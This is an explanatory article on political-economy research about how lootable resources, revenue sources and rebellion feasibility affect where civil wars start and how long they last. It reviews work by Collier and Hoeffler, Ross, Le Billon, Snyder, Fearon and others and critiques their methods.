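# Lootable resources and revenue type as drivers of armed group growth

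## What do armed groups live on, and which resources are easy for them to take?

An armed group is an organisation outside the state that uses force for its own ends, such as a rebel army, a guerrilla movement, a militia or sometimes a drug cartel. It needs food, weapons, ammunition, transport and usually money to pay its members. In the second half of the 1990s, economists and political scientists began to study where this money came from, and whether diamonds, drugs, oil and extortion helped to start civil wars, made them last longer, or changed the organisations that fought them. The best-known early answer came from the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, who found that countries dependent on exports of primary commodities (raw materials such as oil, minerals and crops) had a higher risk of civil war. Much of the later literature disputes that finding.

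The new interest arose partly because the wars themselves had changed. Malone and Nitzschke (2005), in *Economic Agendas in Civil Wars*, describe how governments and rebels lost superpower support as the Cold War ended and looked for other funding, often from natural resources, smuggling and emigrants' remittances. The loss of patrons may not fully explain this shift, however. Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, found that the number of rebel groups selling contraband (goods such as drugs, gems or timber sold through illegal channels) rose sharply between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, a period that began well before the superpowers withdrew.

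### What counts as a civil war

Researchers who study war statistically usually identify wars by the number of people killed. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group that supplies much of the field's data, defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them a government, use arms against each other and at least 25 people die in battle within a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year is a war. "Civil war" usually means a conflict of this kind between a government and an armed group within the country, though some researchers use the term from 25 deaths and others only for fighting that has killed at least 1,000 people. Battle deaths include civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment, but deliberate killings of civilians are counted separately.

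UCDP defines a formally organised group as any non-governmental group of people who have announced a name and use armed force, which can include a drug cartel. But when two cartels fight each other, no government is a party, so UCDP classes the deaths as non-state conflict. It estimates that such conflicts killed about 14,500 people in 2025 and gives Mexico's cartels as its example. A dataset of civil wars may therefore leave out some very well-funded armed groups, as may studies that use one to measure how money affects "rebels".

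Onset is the start of a war, and duration is how long it lasts. Both depend on coding rules that can look arbitrary. In an example from the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026), a conflict that kills 30 people between June and September enters the data, but one that kills 30 between November and February stays out if neither calendar year reaches 25 deaths. The threshold also applies to each pair of opponents separately, so two rebel groups whose clashes with the government kill 20 people each are both left out. In Eritrea, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the fighting did not reach the threshold until three years later. A single year below 25 deaths also ends an episode of conflict, and a revival afterwards opens a new one, so a long war fought by a small, poor group can be recorded as two short ones.

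Resource money often arrives only after a war has started, so a war's onset and its duration need separate explanations. Malone and Nitzschke point out that Angola's war, the standard example of a conflict over resources, had its roots in an anti-colonial struggle, and that plunder became important only in its later stages. They make a similar point about Burma, Cambodia, Afghanistan, Colombia, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where gems or drugs became a prominent source of rebel income only after fighting had broken out. Such income cannot have directly started those wars, but it may explain why some of them lasted for decades.

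### Ways of raising money

The most direct way for an armed group to raise money is to dig something up, cut it down or steal it, and then sell it. Extraction ties the group to a place, because it has to hold the ground and find and feed workers, willing or forced. Theft takes only brief access to someone else's stock, if the thieves know where it is and can carry it off. In *The Geography of “Resource Wars”*, the geographer Philippe Le Billon (2005) puts the diamond revenue of UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola, at up to $3 billion over the 1990s, and thinks that the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone may have earned hundreds of millions from its diamond fields. Both figures are estimates of a hidden trade, so they are probably accurate only to the order of magnitude.

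An armed group that taxes other people's production doesn't have to do the work itself, but it needs a steadier presence. It has to staff checkpoints, know roughly what a harvest or a truckload is worth, and set a rate low enough that producers keep producing. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a peasant-based guerrilla movement, protected farmers on their land and guaranteed them minimum prices for coca, the raw material of cocaine, and for other crops. It drew most of its funds from levies on drug trafficking and cattle ranches.

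Extortion needs fewer people, because a credible threat is enough when the target cannot move, as with mines, plantations and pipelines. According to Le Billon, extractive companies in a war zone sometimes leave, but they generally try to protect their investment by paying whoever holds power, in amounts ranging from a few dollars for a truck at a checkpoint to concessions worth millions. Tax and extortion are hard to distinguish in practice. Even where an armed group protects the people it taxes, Le Billon thinks it is more like a Mafia than a welfare state.

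Smuggling pays because the same good has a different price or legal status on each side of a border. To smuggle, a group needs routes, officials who don't intervene, and traders at the other end. Smuggling can be a business by itself, or the last stage of a trade in goods the group has mined or taxed.

Armed groups can also raise money in places without natural resources. To collect ransom, a group needs a captive whose family, employer or government will pay, a place to hide the captive and a way to bargain. To get money from a foreign state, it needs a state with its own reasons to pay, and that state can stop paying. To raise money from a diaspora (emigrants and refugees living abroad), it needs collectors in foreign cities and a cause that the diaspora still cares about. Ballentine and Nitzschke (2005), in *Profiting from Peace*, name Sri Lanka, the Balkans and Afghanistan as places where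 war economies grew on diaspora remittances, diverted aid or contraband trade instead of natural resources. A list of resource-rich countries would therefore miss some of the places where rebels can find money.

Few armed groups rely on one source of support for long. Over four decades of conflict, UNITA drew on support from China and several Western-aligned governments, on foreign investments, and on gold, timber, wildlife and diamonds. Diamonds became its main source only after the Cold War. Most research has still concentrated on natural resources, partly because they are often the only thing of value in the poor countries where most civil wars occur, and partly because mines and forests stay in place during the fighting.

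### Lootable, obstructable, legal

Rebels can turn some resources into cash much more easily than others. In 2003 the political scientist Michael Ross, whose later count of contraband-selling groups appears above, proposed sorting resources by lootability, obstructability and legality.

A resource is lootable if a few people with simple tools can extract or seize it and carry it to a buyer. Alluvial diamonds, which rivers have washed out of the rock and spread through gravel, are the usual example, since a digger needs little beyond a shovel and a sieve. A resource's value per kilogram matters as much as the tools needed to extract it. Le Billon gives approximate prices in producing countries during the 1990s of up to $500,000 a kilogram for alluvial gems, $2 for copper, $1.50 for coffee, 12 cents for oil and 10 cents for timber. A million dollars' worth of the best stones therefore weighs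 two kilograms, which one courier can carry. The same value in coffee weighs about 670 tonnes, and in crude oil more than 8,000 tonnes, enough to fill a small tanker.

A resource is obstructable if a small force can block its transport. The clearest case is oil in a long overland pipeline. A few men with explosives can stop the flow anywhere along hundreds of kilometres, and a company will often pay them not to. Rebels can therefore live off oil they never own. Gems and cocaine are hard to obstruct because smugglers can carry them out in a pocket or a light aircraft, and this portability also makes them easy to loot. It helps rebels who are selling them and hinders a government that wants to stop the sale.

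The third property is whether the good is legal on domestic and world markets. Le Billon (2009), in *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives*, argues that rebels have the advantage in illegal goods, because a government that traffics in them risks its international standing and the aid that comes with it. Legal goods favour the government, because buyers should offer a recognised authority a better price than they offer an outlaw. He also distinguishes legal goods from licit ones, which are those people consider morally acceptable. If farmers see nothing wrong with growing an illegal drug crop, a rebel group that protects the crop gains some standing with them as well as income.

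Lootability also seems to be related to a rebellion's aims. Ballentine and Nitzschke see strong indications that unlootable resources (oil, gas and deep-shaft minerals) are associated with separatist wars, as in Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, Aceh in Indonesia, and Sudan. Lootable resources are associated with non-separatist wars, as in Afghanistan, Angola, Colombia, Liberia and Sierra Leone. This pattern is based on a modest number of cases and needs a causal explanation. The most developed explanation is geographical.

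### Where the resource lies

Le Billon's own scheme, published in 2001 and restated in 2005, classifies resources along two dimensions. The first is whether a resource is point or diffuse. Point resources, such as oil fields and deep mines, occupy a few small sites, where capital-intensive companies with small workforces exploit them. Diffuse resources, such as alluvial gems, timber, crops and fish, are spread over wide areas and employ many people. The second dimension is distance from the centre of power, by which Le Billon means political as well as physical distance. A resource is distant if it lies along a porous border, or in the territory of a group that the government excludes or that opposes the government. Combining the two dimensions gives four situations, and a different kind of conflict seems more likely in each.

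Le Billon expects a point resource close to the centre, such as an oil field, to lead to a coup or a fight for control of the state. Rebels cannot run an oil field themselves, and investors and buyers will deal only with the recognised government, so rebels have to take over the government to get the money. In Congo-Brazzaville, where offshore oil made up 85% of export earnings, rival politicians and their militias fought for the capital in 1993–1994 and again in 1997.

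If the point resource is distant, a marginalised group that cannot hope to rule the whole country may try to secede. The group need not be earning anything from the resource at the time. The prospect of future income, or a belief that outsiders are taking it, may be enough to attract recruits. The Free Aceh Movement (GAM) claimed in its 1976 declaration of independence that $15 billion a year in revenue was going to "Javanese neo-colonialists".

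A diffuse resource near the centre involves large numbers of farmers or labourers, and Le Billon expects it to be associated with peasant or mass rebellion. His cases include El Salvador's coffee and the cropland of Chiapas in Mexico. He reasons that an armed group can force people to work for a short time by taking hostages, but cannot supervise thousands of them over a wide area for years. The group therefore has to offer them something in return, and it comes to depend on their consent.

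The remaining combination, diffuse and distant, leads to what he calls warlordism, in which a group seizes a territory, rules it by violence and lives off its trade. If the group fails to take the capital, it can fall back on the area that holds the resource. Charles Taylor's forces in Liberia began a campaign to take the capital, Monrovia, in 1989. International troops kept him out of the presidential palace, so he settled for ruling "Greater Liberia", where he controlled timber, rubber and the port of Buchanan, which handled the country's iron ore exports.

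Le Billon argues that resources provide a context for strategy and make some kinds of conflict more likely than others. He does not claim that oil can lead only to coups and secessions. His scheme is easier to illustrate than to test, because its table of cases contains only conflicts and so cannot show how many distant diamond fields or nearby oil wells have had no war. Some placements are also debatable, such as putting Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a war between two states, in the same cell as coups. Angola appears twice, under secession for the oil of its Cabinda enclave and under warlordism for its diamonds. This is probably right, and it suggests that the argument applies better to regions than to countries.

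### Seven resources under both schemes

The table applies the two classifications to seven goods. The ratings of rebel access by extraction, theft and extortion come from Le Billon. The table applies his rating for alluvial gems and minerals to artisanal gold, which individuals or small teams mine with hand tools or light machinery. The other entries follow from the definitions above.

| Resource | Lootable? | Obstructable? | Legal to trade? | Point or diffuse | Access by extraction / theft / extortion | Conflict to expect |
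|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alluvial diamonds | Yes | No | Yes, outside sanctions | Diffuse | High / high / high | Far: warlordism (Sierra Leone, Angola). Near: mass rebellion |
| Deep-shaft diamonds | No | Hardly | Yes | Point | Low / medium / medium | Far: secession. Near: coup |
| Coca | Yes | No | Mostly not | Diffuse | Not rated | Far: warlordism. Near: mass rebellion |
| Artisanal gold | Yes | No | Yes | Diffuse | High / high / high | Far: warlordism (DR Congo). Near: mass rebellion |
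| Timber | Yes, given roads | Partly | Yes, outside sanctions | Diffuse | Medium / medium / high | Far: warlordism (Liberia, Cambodia). Near: mass rebellion |
| Pipeline oil | Not until someone taps the line | Yes | Yes | Point | Low / medium / high | Far: secession (Sudan). Near: coup |
| Offshore oil | No | No | Yes | Point | Low / low / low | Far: secession (Cabinda). Near: coup (Congo-Brazzaville) |

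The two rows for diamonds show how much geology affects whether rebels can take a resource. Alluvial and deep-shaft diamonds are equally valuable and easy to hide, but deep-shaft diamonds sit in volcanic rock. Mining them takes heavy machinery, a large investment and one guarded site, so rebels can at best rob the mine or threaten it. By Le Billon's count, about two-thirds of the poor countries that produce alluvial diamonds have had an armed conflict, but statistical tests of whether such diamonds raise the risk of war have had mixed results.

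Coca has no rating because Le Billon limited his study to goods with a legal international market. It also doesn't fit neatly into his four cells. Coca grows over wide areas far from the capital, which points to warlordism, but he discusses FARC under mass rebellion because, he argues, it lasted by keeping peasants productive through threats and incentives. The amount of labor a crop needs may matter more than its distance from the capital. A coca field needs farmers who expect to be there for the next harvest, unlike a gravel bed, which a gang can dig and then leave.

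Several of the other labels hold only under certain conditions, and oil is the most important example. Most authors class it as unlootable because rebels cannot drill for it or refine it on any scale. But thieves can cut into a pipeline, fit a valve and draw off crude into drums, trucks or barges, as gangs in the Niger Delta have long done. Le Billon's ratings reflect this, with onshore oil scoring low for extraction but medium for theft. Once people are tapping a pipeline, it behaves less like a point resource, because anyone along its route who has tools and is willing to take the risk can get at the oil. Oil is still heavy, so a group that steals it has to move thousands of tonnes to make real money, and for that it needs vehicles, storage and officials or soldiers who have agreed to ignore the theft.

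Offshore oil does not always keep revenue from a government's rivals, although it looks like the safest resource in the table for a government. In Angola, the offshore fields were beyond UNITA's reach and paid for the government's side of the war. In Congo-Brazzaville, offshore oil gave the government much less protection. President Pascal Lissouba controlled the sector and, on Le Billon's reasoning, should have won quickly in 1997, but he lost after five months. Part of the army stayed out of the fighting, and Angola intervened for his rival, Denis Nguesso. Nguesso also had a share of the oil rent (income above what it costs to produce the oil) without having to seize a platform, because the French company that dominated the sector allegedly favoured him and parallel channels helped to pay for his weapons.

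Roads and machinery can also change how lootable a resource is. In parts of central Africa, transport has decayed so far that only precious and semi-precious minerals are still worth carrying out, so armed groups can seize timber there but cannot profit from it. Le Billon also notes that rebel access depends on how centralised and mechanised production is. Any armed band can enter a gravel field where thousands of people dig by hand, but access becomes much harder if a company fences the field and brings in excavators.

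Armed groups also need buyers for what they take. Rough diamonds have little use to a soldier, and Ballentine and Nitzschke remark that they would be worthless without their carefully guarded status as a luxury. For much of the twentieth century that status depended on a cartel around the South African company De Beers, which largely controlled the production and marketing of rough stones and could influence their price. Diamonds are lootable both because they are easy to dig and because a chain of people will buy them without asking where they came from. UNITA's chain of smugglers, traders and jewellers ran from the battlefields to shops abroad. It had nothing comparable for oil, because the networks that traded crude dealt only with the recognised government in Luanda.

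## Does rebellion break out wherever it can be paid for?

A group with something to sell and a buyer can afford to fight. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler made the stronger claim that the ability to pay for a rebellion largely determines where civil wars begin. They revised the argument several times over about ten years, and the versions differ most in how they explain rebels' motives.

Collier and Hoeffler (2000), in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War*, suggested that the chance to seize primary commodity exports causes conflict, and that the fighting then produces grievances, which lead diasporas to pay for more fighting. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Greed and grievance in civil wars*, reported that "greed considerably outperforms grievance" as an explanation.

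Collier and Hoeffler's later journal article, *Greed and grievance in civil war* (2004), is more careful. They compare rebellion to murder, which needs both a motive and an opportunity. Political scientists had mostly looked for unusual motives, such as severe inequality or repression. Collier and Hoeffler thought motives might be too common to explain much, because greed is widespread and every society may contain groups with exaggerated grievances. On this view, countries differ mainly in whether such people have the means to fight. Collier and Hoeffler also conceded that they could not observe motives, so their data could not distinguish greedy rebels from sincere but mistaken ones.

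The study used national statistics for 161 countries between 1960 and 1999, a period with 79 civil wars. Some were proxies for opportunity, such as commodity exports, the number of emigrants in the United States, school enrolment among young men and economic growth. Others were proxies for grievance, such as inequality of income and land, political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions. With everything else at its average, a country with no commodity exports had a 1% risk of a war starting within five years. The risk peaked at about 22% when such exports were worth a third of gross domestic product (GDP). Inequality had no detectable effect, and neither did political rights once the economic measures were included. The only grievance measure that still had an effect was ethnic dominance, where the largest group makes up 45–90% of the population, which nearly doubled the risk.

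The simple averages were less favourable to the theory, since countries where war broke out were slightly less dependent on commodity exports than countries that stayed at peace (14.9% of GDP against 16.9%). The effect appears only as a curve, because the peaceful countries tended to have either very low or very high commodity exports. Collier and Hoeffler suggest that a government with enough resource money, such as Saudi Arabia's, can make rebellion militarily impossible.

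### Feasibility without motive

In *Beyond greed and grievance* (2009), Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner dropped the claim about motive. Their feasibility hypothesis is that rebellion will occur wherever it is financially and militarily possible. Whoever first takes the opportunity sets the aims, which may be political, religious or commercial. Those aims can change, since easy loot may attract recruits who care mainly about it.

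The feasibility hypothesis allows for any motive, so evidence that particular rebels sincerely hated their government does not refute it. A critic would have to show that feasibility makes little difference to the risk of war, or that many countries where rebellion is easy stay peaceful because nobody there has a serious grievance.

Collier and colleagues divided the years 1965 to 2004 into five-year periods and asked whether a war began in each country in each period. They counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, and left out periods in which a war was already under way. Their main analysis is a logit regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no event. It uses 1,063 observations from 172 countries, including 71 war starts. They began with a long list of factors and removed the weakest one at a time.

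The table gives their estimates. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty. Most researchers treat this as the minimum standard.

| Factor | Change | Five-year risk of war | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity exports | None to 25% of GDP | 2.2% to 5.0% | 10% |
| Income per head | Halved from the average | 4.6% to 5.3% | 10% |
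| Economic growth | One percentage point faster | 4.6% to 4.0% | 1% |
| Time since last war | 10 years to 20 years | 14.2% to 8.6% | 1% |
| Population | Doubled | 4.6% to 5.5% | 1% |
| Ethnic and religious diversity | Index doubled from 18% to 36% | 4.6% to 6.7% | 1% |
| Former French colony in Africa, until 1999 | Without and with this status | 8.2% to 2.6% | 5% |
| Young men (aged 15–29) as share of population | Doubled | 4.6% to 19.7% | Not significant (p = 0.12) |
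| Mountainous terrain | Nepal, if flat and as it is | 3.5% to 7.0% | Not significant (p = 0.14) |

The estimated effect of commodity exports is much smaller than the 2004 estimate. Going from no exports to the most dangerous level multiplied the risk by about twenty in the 2004 estimate, but only roughly doubles it in the newer one. Most of that increase comes at low levels of exports. The average country in the sample already exported commodities worth 16% of GDP and had a risk of 4.6%, so moving it to the most dangerous level adds less than half a percentage point. The result is not statistically significant in several of the paper's own checks, including one that uses Uppsala data on wars, and critics have also questioned the export figures and the direction of causation.

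Collier and colleagues base their case for feasibility mainly on the last three rows, which were new. They argue that income, growth and exports could each indicate either motive or opportunity. A poor country, for instance, has both angry citizens and cheap recruits. Mountains give rebels somewhere to hide, young men are the people rebels recruit, and France kept bases in its former colonies and in practice guaranteed their governments' security.

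Two of these three variables are not significant in the main analysis. Mountains are not significant in any of the checks either, but the share of young men is significant at the 1% level when missing data are filled in to include all 84 wars on the paper's list. Doubling that share is an extreme comparison, though, because young men made up 13.3% of the population on average where wars began and 12.9% where they did not.

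The French security guarantee is the best evidence in the paper. Collier and colleagues could not think of a way to explain its effect by motive, and it was the only factor to remain significant when they tested it against being a former French colony anywhere and being in sub-Saharan Africa. But the result depends on few events. Their averages imply four war starts in 107 country-periods under the guarantee, and the effect loses significance if they count only each country's first war or switch to the Uppsala data. A French garrison also makes a rebellion likely to lose however well funded it is, so the finding supports the military half of the hypothesis but provides little evidence about the financial half.

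The paper's most striking number seems to be a mistake. Collier and colleagues imagine two territories with 50 million people each. The first is a single country where five conditions all work against rebels, and its risk of war is 0.3%. The second consists of five countries of 10 million where the conditions all favour rebels, and they put the chance of a war somewhere in it at 99.8% within five years. They conclude that where rebellion is feasible, it will occur. But a footnote gives the risk in each small country as 28.5%. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five stay at peace is 0.715 to the fifth power, or about 19%, which makes the chance of at least one war about 81%. (One minus 0.285 to the fifth power does give 99.8%, but that is the chance that the five countries do not *all* have wars.)

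An 81% risk is very high, but the 28.5% matters more for the hypothesis. It means that a country whose geography, population and exports all favour rebels would still avoid civil war over five years about seven times in ten. Collier and colleagues held income, growth and the time since the last war at their averages, so they could reply that changing these might make rebellion easier still. Even so, "rebellion becomes much more likely" describes their estimates better than "rebellion will occur". They call the evidence "not decisive" and ask for field studies that measure feasibility directly.

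### How much does a rebellion cost?

The idea that the need for money limits rebellion doesn't depend on the regressions. Collier and colleagues compare the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in north-eastern Sri Lanka, with the British Conservative Party, then a well-funded opposition party. The Tigers spent an estimated $200–350 million a year, while the Conservatives spent about $50 million in a far richer country. By the paper's estimate, the Tigers' budget was at least 10,000 times higher as a share of GDP.

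That ratio is inflated because it compares the Tigers' spending with the GDP of north-eastern Sri Lanka alone, but the Conservatives' spending with the GDP of all of Britain. Using Sri Lanka's whole GDP, about $24 billion in 2005, brings the ratio down to between 400 and 700. Even so, a rebel army costs far more than a political party relative to GDP, because it has to feed and arm full-time fighters, while a party can run on subscriptions and volunteers. Most groups that oppose a government could never raise that kind of money.

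The Tigers are an odd example for a theory about natural resources, however, since much of their money came from Tamils living abroad. Their budget is also that of an established army after two decades of war. A new rebellion may need only a few dozen men, some rifles and a place to hide, and can raise larger sums after surviving its first year. If so, the money that determines whether a war starts could be quite small, and could come from somewhere other than the resource that later pays for the fighting.

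### Thirteen wars, and selling what you don't yet have

Michael Ross looked for the money at this early stage in *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?* (2004), which studied thirteen wars in which resources were especially likely to have played a part, including those in Angola, Sierra Leone, Colombia and Aceh. He listed seven ways resources might affect a war, worked out what each would look like in the historical record, and checked the cases. His negative findings are the most informative, because a mechanism missing even from these wars is probably not common elsewhere. But like Le Billon's scheme, the study includes no peaceful countries, so it can't show how often resource wealth leads to war.

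Two of the most popular explanations for the start of wars failed this test. One was that rebels loot resources to pay for setting up their organisation. Ross did not find rebels doing this before the wars began, although many looted resources afterwards. The other was that mining or drilling angers local people into revolt. He did find that oil, other minerals and drugs had contributed to conflict, for instance by encouraging separatism in Aceh and Sudan, but that legal farm products had not. This is a problem for a theory that groups coffee and cocoa with diamonds.

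He also described a way of paying for war that earlier writers had missed, which he called "booty futures". A rebel leader who controls no mine or oil field sells the right to exploit one that he hopes to capture. The buyer, which may be a company or a neighbouring ruler, pays in advance with money or weapons. The concession will be worth something only if the rebels win, so the buyer should get it cheaply. The rebels spend the proceeds on the campaign, which makes them more likely to win and deliver the concession.

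An armed group can fund a war before it has looted anything by promising backers future access to a resource, which need not be lootable. In Congo-Brazzaville, Denis Nguesso could offer a future government's goodwill to people who wanted access to the offshore oil. Sierra Leone's war began in a similar way in 1991, when the RUF invaded from Liberia with money and equipment from Charles Taylor, who wanted access to the diamond regions.

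Ross's findings support the feasibility hypothesis in one respect, since they show how a group with no income can raise the money to rebel. But they also make feasibility harder to separate from motive, because the oil or diamonds that persuade an outsider to pay for a war are also the prize for winning, and so a reason to fight. And if the rebels' first money comes from a sponsor, a country's exports may be a poor guide to whether anyone there can afford to rebel.

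### Is grievance just badly measured?

Collier and Hoeffler's case against grievance relies on national averages, which many political scientists think are the wrong way to measure it. If a government bars one ethnic group, a tenth of the population, from the army, the ministries and the courts, the country may still have ordinary income inequality and a respectable democracy score. A diversity index counts the group but doesn't measure how the state treats it, so the index would be the same if the group ran the government.

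In *Ethno-Nationalist Dyads and Civil War*, Cederman objects to such national measures and instead pairs each government with the groups excluded from it, using digital maps to locate those groups. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that highly diverse countries are no more prone to conflict than others, but that states that exclude large parts of their population on ethnic grounds are more likely to face armed rebellion. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) found that exclusion from central power makes a group more likely to fight the government, especially if it has recently lost power.

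This seriously weakens the claim that grievances don't matter. The weak results of 2004 could easily reflect poor measurement. The diversity measure has also been unstable, since a mixture of ethnic and religious groups made a country safer in the 2004 study but more dangerous in the 2009 one.

The feasibility hypothesis is not refuted, though. Many excluded groups never take up arms, so exclusion alone can't explain when a rebellion begins. Cederman and colleagues also found that a group's capacity to mobilise raises the risk, which is close to what Collier means by feasibility. Excluded groups often live far from the capital, where the state is weak and rebels can hide, so part of what looks like grievance could be opportunity. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that mountain regions may be unusually poor, so part of what looks like opportunity could also be grievance. Probably both matter,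 and each matters more when the other is present, but a regression that treats "greed" and "grievance" as rivals is badly designed to detect this.

### Who gets the diamonds?

Another objection is that some countries had lootable wealth for decades without a civil war. Siaka Stevens ruled Sierra Leone from 1968 to 1985 and handed power peacefully to a successor, even though the country already had the alluvial diamonds that later funded the RUF. Snyder (2004) argues in *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* that whether such wealth leads to civil war depends on who controls extraction.

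He distinguishes four arrangements: private actors keep all the income, the state takes it all, the two share it, or nobody extracts anything. A ruler would like to take everything, but lootable goods are too easy for others to extract, and no government can openly run a cocaine business. Sharing is the best a ruler can realistically get. Private actors would rather not share, so the ruler has to threaten to shut the trade down or offer something in return, such as protection from competitors or help in making illegal profits legal.

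Stevens did both. His partners were Lebanese diamond dealers, who had the credit and foreign contacts to sell stones abroad. They were barred from citizenship, so they could not challenge him for office or easily resist him. During his first five years, their share of diamond dealing licences rose from 15% to 78%, and his paramilitary police suppressed illicit mining outside their networks. In return, the dealers helped finance his government.

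The bargain failed as the dealers grew rich enough to hire their own armed men while Stevens, who feared a coup, kept the regular army to about 2,000 soldiers. His successor, Joseph Momoh, could not take over Stevens's personal arrangement with the dealers. In 1988 official diamond exports were worth $22,000, while the Lebanese syndicates exported stones worth an estimated $250 million a year. Momoh could not pay his soldiers, and the army fell apart when the RUF invaded in 1991.

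Until about 1990, opium helped to fund some of the roughly 25 ethnic armies on Burma's borders. The military government then offered them ceasefires that left them in control of the drug trade in their areas, and let traffickers declare undocumented wealth for a flat tax of 25%. Opium output more than doubled between 1986 and 1996, while most of the insurgencies stopped fighting. On a simple reading of the feasibility hypothesis, the extra money should have led to more war.

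Collier and colleagues could answer that Stevens's hold on the diamond trade made rebellion infeasible, so Sierra Leone fits their hypothesis in both periods. This is reasonable but risks being circular. If we call rebellion feasible only where the ruler has lost control, and infer that loss of control from the fact that a rebellion started, no evidence could disprove the hypothesis. Testing it requires a measure of control taken before the war. Commodity exports don't provide one, because their level doesn't depend on who receives the money. Snyder also criticises the export measure for combining lootable goods, such as alluvial diamonds, with unlootable ones, such as oil and copper.

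His own evidence has limits. He chose two countries because their histories contrast, and a ruler's strength may explain both his share in the diamond trade and the absence of rebellion. Botswana, another of his examples, is weak evidence because its diamonds come mostly from large industrial mines. Burma's ceasefires were also less durable than they looked in 2004. The army and the Kachin, one of the larger ethnic movements, went back to war in 2011, and the coup of 2021 led to fighting across much of the country.

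## How far can the link between resources and war be trusted?

Most of the early findings rest on a single ratio, a country's primary commodity exports divided by its GDP. That ratio can rise because exports grow or because the rest of the economy shrinks, as it does in war. Ross, who says he regrets using the ratio in his own earlier work, points out that factories can close or leave, while a mine must stay where the ore is and may be in a guarded enclave. Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the supposed cause may itself result from conflict or from a third factor that also produces conflict.

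A country might have a GDP of $10 billion, including $1.5 billion from mines that export all their output, giving it a commodity share of 15%. An insurgency begins in the provinces but kills too few people to count as a war. Investors cancel factories, tourists stay away and banks stop lending, shrinking the rest of the economy from $8.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The mines still export the same tonnage at the same price, so GDP is now $5 billion and the commodity share has doubled to 30%. If the fighting then becomes deadly enough to count as a war, the war will appear in the data after the rise in commodity share, even though the insurgency caused that rise.

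In a dataset, this looks like a country that became dependent on minerals and then collapsed into war. *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* (Fearon 2005) re-ran Collier and Hoeffler's model, and its coefficients imply that raising primary commodity exports from 15% to 30% of GDP multiplies the odds of war by about 2.5, if nothing else changes. In the example, that entire apparent effect is reverse causation, because violence raised the share by shrinking GDP. Measuring the share before the war starts, the usual precaution, doesn't help, because the violence that drove out the factories came even earlier. The halving of GDP is extreme, and a fall of one fifth would raise the share only to about 19%. But the bias always makes resources look more dangerous than they are.

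A third factor could cause both resource dependence and war, so the two could be correlated even if neither causes the other. Ross's example is weak rule of law. A state that can't enforce contracts attracts little manufacturing, so it depends on raw materials, and it may also be bad at preventing rebellion.

The figures are also missing or misleading for many of the countries that matter most. Ross found gaps in the World Bank's fuel export data for Angola, Congo-Brazzaville, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, among others. In the same data, fuel made up at least 1% of goods exports in 127 countries in some year between 1965 and 1997, although only 85 countries produced petroleum in that period and only 39 exported it. Many of the others were refining imported oil, re-exporting other countries' oil, or selling coal or peat.

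### One dataset, two ways of cutting it up

Collier and Hoeffler found that commodity exports had a strong effect on war, but Fearon and David Laitin had found none using the same export measure and a similar list of wars. To find out why, Fearon took Collier and Hoeffler's data and changed one thing at a time.

Fearon's most important change was to use single years where Collier and Hoeffler had divided 1960–1999 into five-year blocks. He did this because the records give the year each war began, and nothing in the theory requires blocks that start in 1960 instead of 1961. With five-year blocks, chance alone would produce a result for commodity exports as strong as the one found less than 0.1% of the time. With single years, the figure was about 8%, and it rose to 15% when Fearon also dropped the measure of ethnic and religious diversity, which had no detectable effect in the annual data.

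Much of the difference comes from missing wars. The five-year design requires the economy's growth rate over the previous five-year period, and an observation without that figure is dropped. Collier and Hoeffler's analysis lost 27 of the 79 wars on their list, nearly all for lack of growth data. Annual data recover most of them. Wars are rare, so losing a third of them can change the estimates a great deal. The losses are also unlikely to be random, because governments fighting for survival tend to stop collecting statistics.

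Fearon used multiple imputation to check whether missing data affected the link between commodity dependence and war. This method fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the rest of the data, analyses each completed dataset, and combines the results so that the final estimate reflects uncertainty about the missing values. In the original five-year analysis, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of commodity dependence raised the risk of war from 1.1% to 11%. With the gaps filled, it rose from 2.3% to 7.4%. In annual data with the gaps filled, the effect was no longer significant.

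This makes the commodity result fragile, but it may still be true. Risk still roughly triples, from 2.3% to 7.4%. The annual design also has a weakness, because the export measure exists only at five-year intervals and Fearon had to interpolate the years between. But a reliable finding should not depend on control variables that have no clear effect themselves, and the results for income, population and growth held up much better under the same changes.

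Fearon also found almost no support for Collier and Hoeffler's idea that very high commodity exports make a country safer. When he estimated the relationship without assuming its shape, the risk of war rose until exports reached about 20–25% of GDP and then stayed flat. The rise was limited to larger countries. Among countries with more than 12.2 million people, wars began in 5.7% of five-year periods where commodity exports were low and 17.8% where they were high. Among those with fewer than 3.5 million people, the figures were 4.3% and 2.9%.

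### What the measure leaves out

The study's export measure excludes diamonds, even though Collier told the *New York Times* when the World Bank publicised the study in 2000 that "diamonds are the guerrilla's best friend". Fearon points out that the measure leaves out the trade category for precious stones and, necessarily, illegal drugs. It covers mainly oil and cash crops, from which rebels can rarely make large profits because they don't control a national system of production or distribution.

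Fearon suspected that oil was behind much of the association between commodity exports and war. Fuel exports and total commodity exports correlate at 0.79, where 1 means they move together perfectly. When the annual model included both and left out the weaker controls, fuel exports had a significant effect and total commodity exports did not. In the five-year model, total commodity exports held up better than fuel exports, so the finding about oil also depends on the model's design.

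He doubts that oil leads to war by paying for new rebellions. He argues instead that a government with easy oil revenue has less reason to build a tax administration that reaches the whole country, and so ends up weaker than other governments at the same level of income. Oil also makes the state, or an oil-producing region, more worth capturing. To test whether oil weakens governments, he used investors' ratings of how reliably 115 governments honoured contracts. Oil exporters scored lower than their income would predict. The effect for other commodities was small, and was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for fuel. This is suggestive, but a government that cheats foreign investors may still be able to police its villages, which is what should matter for rebellion.

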